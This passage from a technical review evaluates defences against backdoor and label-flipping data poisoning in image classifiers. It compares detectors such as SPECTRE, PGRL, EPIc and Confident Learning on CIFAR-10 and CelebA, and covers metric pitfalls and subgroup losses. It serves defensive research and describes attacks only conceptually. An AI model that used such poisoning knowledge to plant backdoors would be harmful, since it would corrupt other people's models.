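Training on correct labels gave an accuracy of 92.6%. Deleting images improved accuracy in three of the four cases, because the false labels had reduced accuracy more than losing clean data did. Jha and colleagues reported 91.5% accuracy and 1.7% attack success for SPECTRE on trucks and deer, so Dey and Islam's version of SPECTRE is a fair baseline.

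### How much accuracy a false alarm costs

The same false positive rate can have very different effects on accuracy. SPECTRE deleted 17.6% of the clean images in the truck-to-deer attack, and the network was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than one trained on correct labels. PGRL lost far more accuracy with fewer false positives.

PGRL gives full weight to the 90% of samples closest to the trusted ones. Guo and colleagues lowered that share in steps, using the Pattern attack at a 5% ratio. With 60% of the samples at full weight, the FPR rose from 0.02 to 0.04, and with 30% it was 0.08. When no sample was guaranteed full weight, the FPR reached 0.11 and clean accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The TPR stayed at 0.99 throughout, so lowering the share brought no benefit.

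The difference probably comes from PGRL's negative weights, which make the network unlearn clean images instead of leaving them out of training, although the two experiments also use different networks and training schedules.

### Choosing a detector by its score

Papers usually rank detectors by AUROC or AUPRC, without retraining a network on the data left after filtering. To test whether the ranking still holds after retraining, Dey and Islam used five detectors, all with DINOv2 features, to delete 2,728 images each in the dog-to-cat attack. One was Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors. It compares each image's given label with class probabilities from a classifier, here one that had not trained on that image.

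| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreeing neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Difference in similarity among neighbours | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| Plain prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.7% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |

Confident Learning has a higher AUROC than trimmed prototypes, but it leaves an attack success rate of 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for trimmed prototypes. Ranking the two methods by AUROC also gave the wrong order for cars relabelled as trucks, where Confident Learning scored 0.961 and trimmed prototypes 0.959. The order was right for trucks and deer, and also for cats relabelled as dogs, where the AUROCs differed by only 0.001.

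AUROC is a poor measure here because the defender acts only on the top of the ranking. Suppose there are 1,500 poisons and the defender deletes the 2,728 top-ranked images. Detector A places 1,275 poisons among those images and scatters the other 225 at random over the rest of the ranking. Detector B places only 750 among them and the other 750 in the next 3,000 positions. If poisons and clean images are evenly mixed within each part of the ranking, A has an AUROC of about 0.91 and B about 0.96. But after deletion, A leaves 225 poisons in the training set and B leaves 750.

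The prototype score resembles detector A, since the flipped dogs that score zero lower its AUROC but lie beyond any reasonable cutoff.

AUPRC is a much better guide than AUROC, since it separates both prototype checks from the other three detectors. Dey and Islam point out that it fails in smaller comparisons. Trimming the prototypes raised AUPRC but also raised attack success from 23.0% to 25.7%, and the two neighbour checks show a similar reversal. These differences are about three points, and the trimmed-prototype result had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs, so the reversals could be due to chance, whereas the evidence against AUROC is strong.

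The number of poisoned samples left after deletion explains most of the results. In the truck-to-deer attack, the neighbour check left about 130 flips and an attack success rate of 8.6%, while plain prototypes left at most 22 flips and a success rate of 0.4%. In the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour check left about 480 flips and plain prototypes left somewhere between 120 and 380.

### When catching more poisons stops helping

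When the attacker chose flips to evade the prototype score, Dey and Islam found that the neighbour score caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype score only 28.4%, but the attack success rates after retraining were nearly the same. They conclude that there is a limit to what deletion can achieve, and suggest trying relabelling or down-weighting suspected samples next.

The ceiling may be specific to this attack, in which the flipped dogs look like cats and do little to plant the backdoor. If so, catching more of them would help little at any detection rate. Against the ordinary dog-to-cat attack, attack success was still much lower with detectors that caught more flips.

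Deleting more samples stops helping once too few poisons remain to plant a backdoor. In the truck-to-deer attack, raising the number of neighbours from 200 to 500 lowered attack success from 0.7% to 0.3%, compared with 0.1% for a network trained on correct labels. At that point, each further deletion is likely to remove a clean image.

### Which clean samples are lost

A label check flags clean images that look like another class, so its false alarms tend to remove difficult, rare or ambiguous examples. Losing a random 2% of CIFAR-10 would barely affect the retrained model, but these examples matter more than their number suggests, as ASD's low accuracy without its last stage showed.

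The losses are probably concentrated in a few classes as well. Catching 90% of the dog-to-cat flips meant losing 2,082 clean images, but Dey and Islam don't break these down by class. If nearly all of them were cats and dogs, the defender would lose about a fifth of the clean cat and dog images, even though the FPR for the whole dataset would be only 4.3%.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured losses by subgroup. They trained a network to classify hair as blond or not blond, using a sample of about 16,000 face photographs from CelebA. Blond men made up 0.9% of the sample, about 150 images. The attacker added a white square to roughly 160 images of non-blond men and labelled them "blond".

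The defence was EPIc, which repeatedly removes samples whose gradients are isolated, meaning they push the network's weights in an unusual direction. It removed nearly all the poisons and a similar proportion of the blond men. To isolate the effect of removing blond men, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran a version of EPIc that kept them all.

| Version of EPIc | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst subgroup | Attack success |
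|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men protected | 93.9% | 54.8% | 0.3% |
| Standard | 94.0% | 40.5% | 0.1% |
| Blond men removed as early as possible | 93.7% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

Standard EPIc lowered accuracy on the worst subgroup, blond men, by 14.3 percentage points, while average accuracy stayed the same. If blond men are also 0.9% of the test images, that drop would change the average by just 0.13 points. On Waterbirds, a smaller set of bird photographs, the losses were three to seven points, which is within the variation between runs.

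EPIc doesn't use pseudo-labels, so this is indirect evidence about defences that do, but they could easily make the same mistake. About 98% of the men in the sample are not blond. If the features reflect sex more strongly than hair colour, a blond man's nearest neighbours will be men labelled "not blond", and a neighbour vote will reject his correct label. Trusted images may not help. Only about 6% of the blond people are men, so a random set of ten trusted blond images has a 53% chance of containing no men. Balancing the trusted images by class, which reduced SAGE's false alarms, wouldn't solve this because blond men are a subgroup within a class.

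Giving difficult samples extra weight is a common way to help small subgroups, but it also helps the attacker. Just Train Twice, one such method, trains a network briefly, then runs training a second time with many copies of the images it got wrong. On the full CelebA data, it selected 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisons for copying. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues kept the poisons out of the copied images. Combining such methods with EPIc didn't solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority samples, and milder settings left enough poisons for the extra weighting to amplify.

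A sample's loss might still separate the two groups in principle. On clean data, the network's average loss was 0.07 for men who were not blond and 1.90 for blond men. An image with a loss of 0.07 has a predicted probability of 0.93 for "not blond" and 0.07 for "blond". Relabelling the image as "blond" would therefore raise its loss to about −ln 0.07, or 2.7, which is higher than the 1.90 average for genuine blond men.

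Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes. If an attacker relabels images from the group the network has learned best, the network gives their false labels a lower average probability than it gives the true labels of any genuine group. They see this as a problem for methods that amplify high-loss samples, but it is mildly encouraging for a defender, because a cutoff above the minority's losses could remove many poisons and spare most of the minority. However, individual samples vary widely around these averages. Their proof guarantees that a poison has a higher loss than a minority sample at least 90% of the time only if the standard deviation of the probabilities is at most 0.12 times the gap between the two group averages. The network must also not have learned the trigger.

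A more direct remedy is to look for outliers within each subgroup, as *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) does for every sensitive subgroup of every class. It removes suspected samples from one subgroup at a time, retrains the model and tests it on clean validation data to help locate the poisons. Searching within subgroups prevents the method from treating a whole minority as outliers, but the defender needs to know each sample's subgroup, which many datasets don't record.

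### What a fair evaluation reports

Published results rarely include all the numbers a defender needs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet-1k dataset. Few papers covered clean-label attacks or attackers who know the defence, and hardly any reported running time or memory use. Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack.

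An evaluation of a label check should report at least the following:

- The TPR and FPR, with the number of poisoned and clean samples removed. Against one gradient-matching attack, SAGE and EPIc both left an attack success rate of 5%, but SAGE removed 897 images and EPIc 20,174. EPIc's removals included only about 60 of the 500 poisons, fewer than random deletion would have caught, so its low attack success rate cannot be due to good detection.
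- How the defender chose the deletion threshold, and whether that required the number of poisons, the target class or verified samples.
- The clean accuracy and attack success rate of a network retrained on the remaining data, over several training runs. Dey and Islam found that two runs with identical settings could differ by about one percentage point in clean accuracy.
- The accuracy for each class, and for known subgroups, since the average can hide a large loss.
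- Results at several poisoning ratios, including low ones like the 0.3% at which ABL missed nearly all the poisons.
- The total computing time. Dey and Islam's check and the final training run took 1.08 times as long as training once. SPECTRE took twice as long as training once, because it needs a network trained on the poisoned data before it can score anything.
- A run on unpoisoned data, with and without the defence.

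Even a network trained on clean data without a defence assigns some images with the trigger to the target class. Guo and colleagues found that this happened to 3% of images with the Pattern trigger, 1% with the AdapBlend trigger and 6% with the Freq trigger. In the Pattern and Freq tests, an attack success rate of 2% after a defence is therefore not evidence that a backdoor survived.

The unpoisoned run with the defence shows what an owner loses by using it when there is no attack. Abad and colleagues found that papers seldom report this. An owner who screens every new dataset will probably face no attack most of the time. A check with an FPR of 2% then removes 1,000 of 50,000 good images, and the owner cannot tell from that number alone that nothing was wrong.
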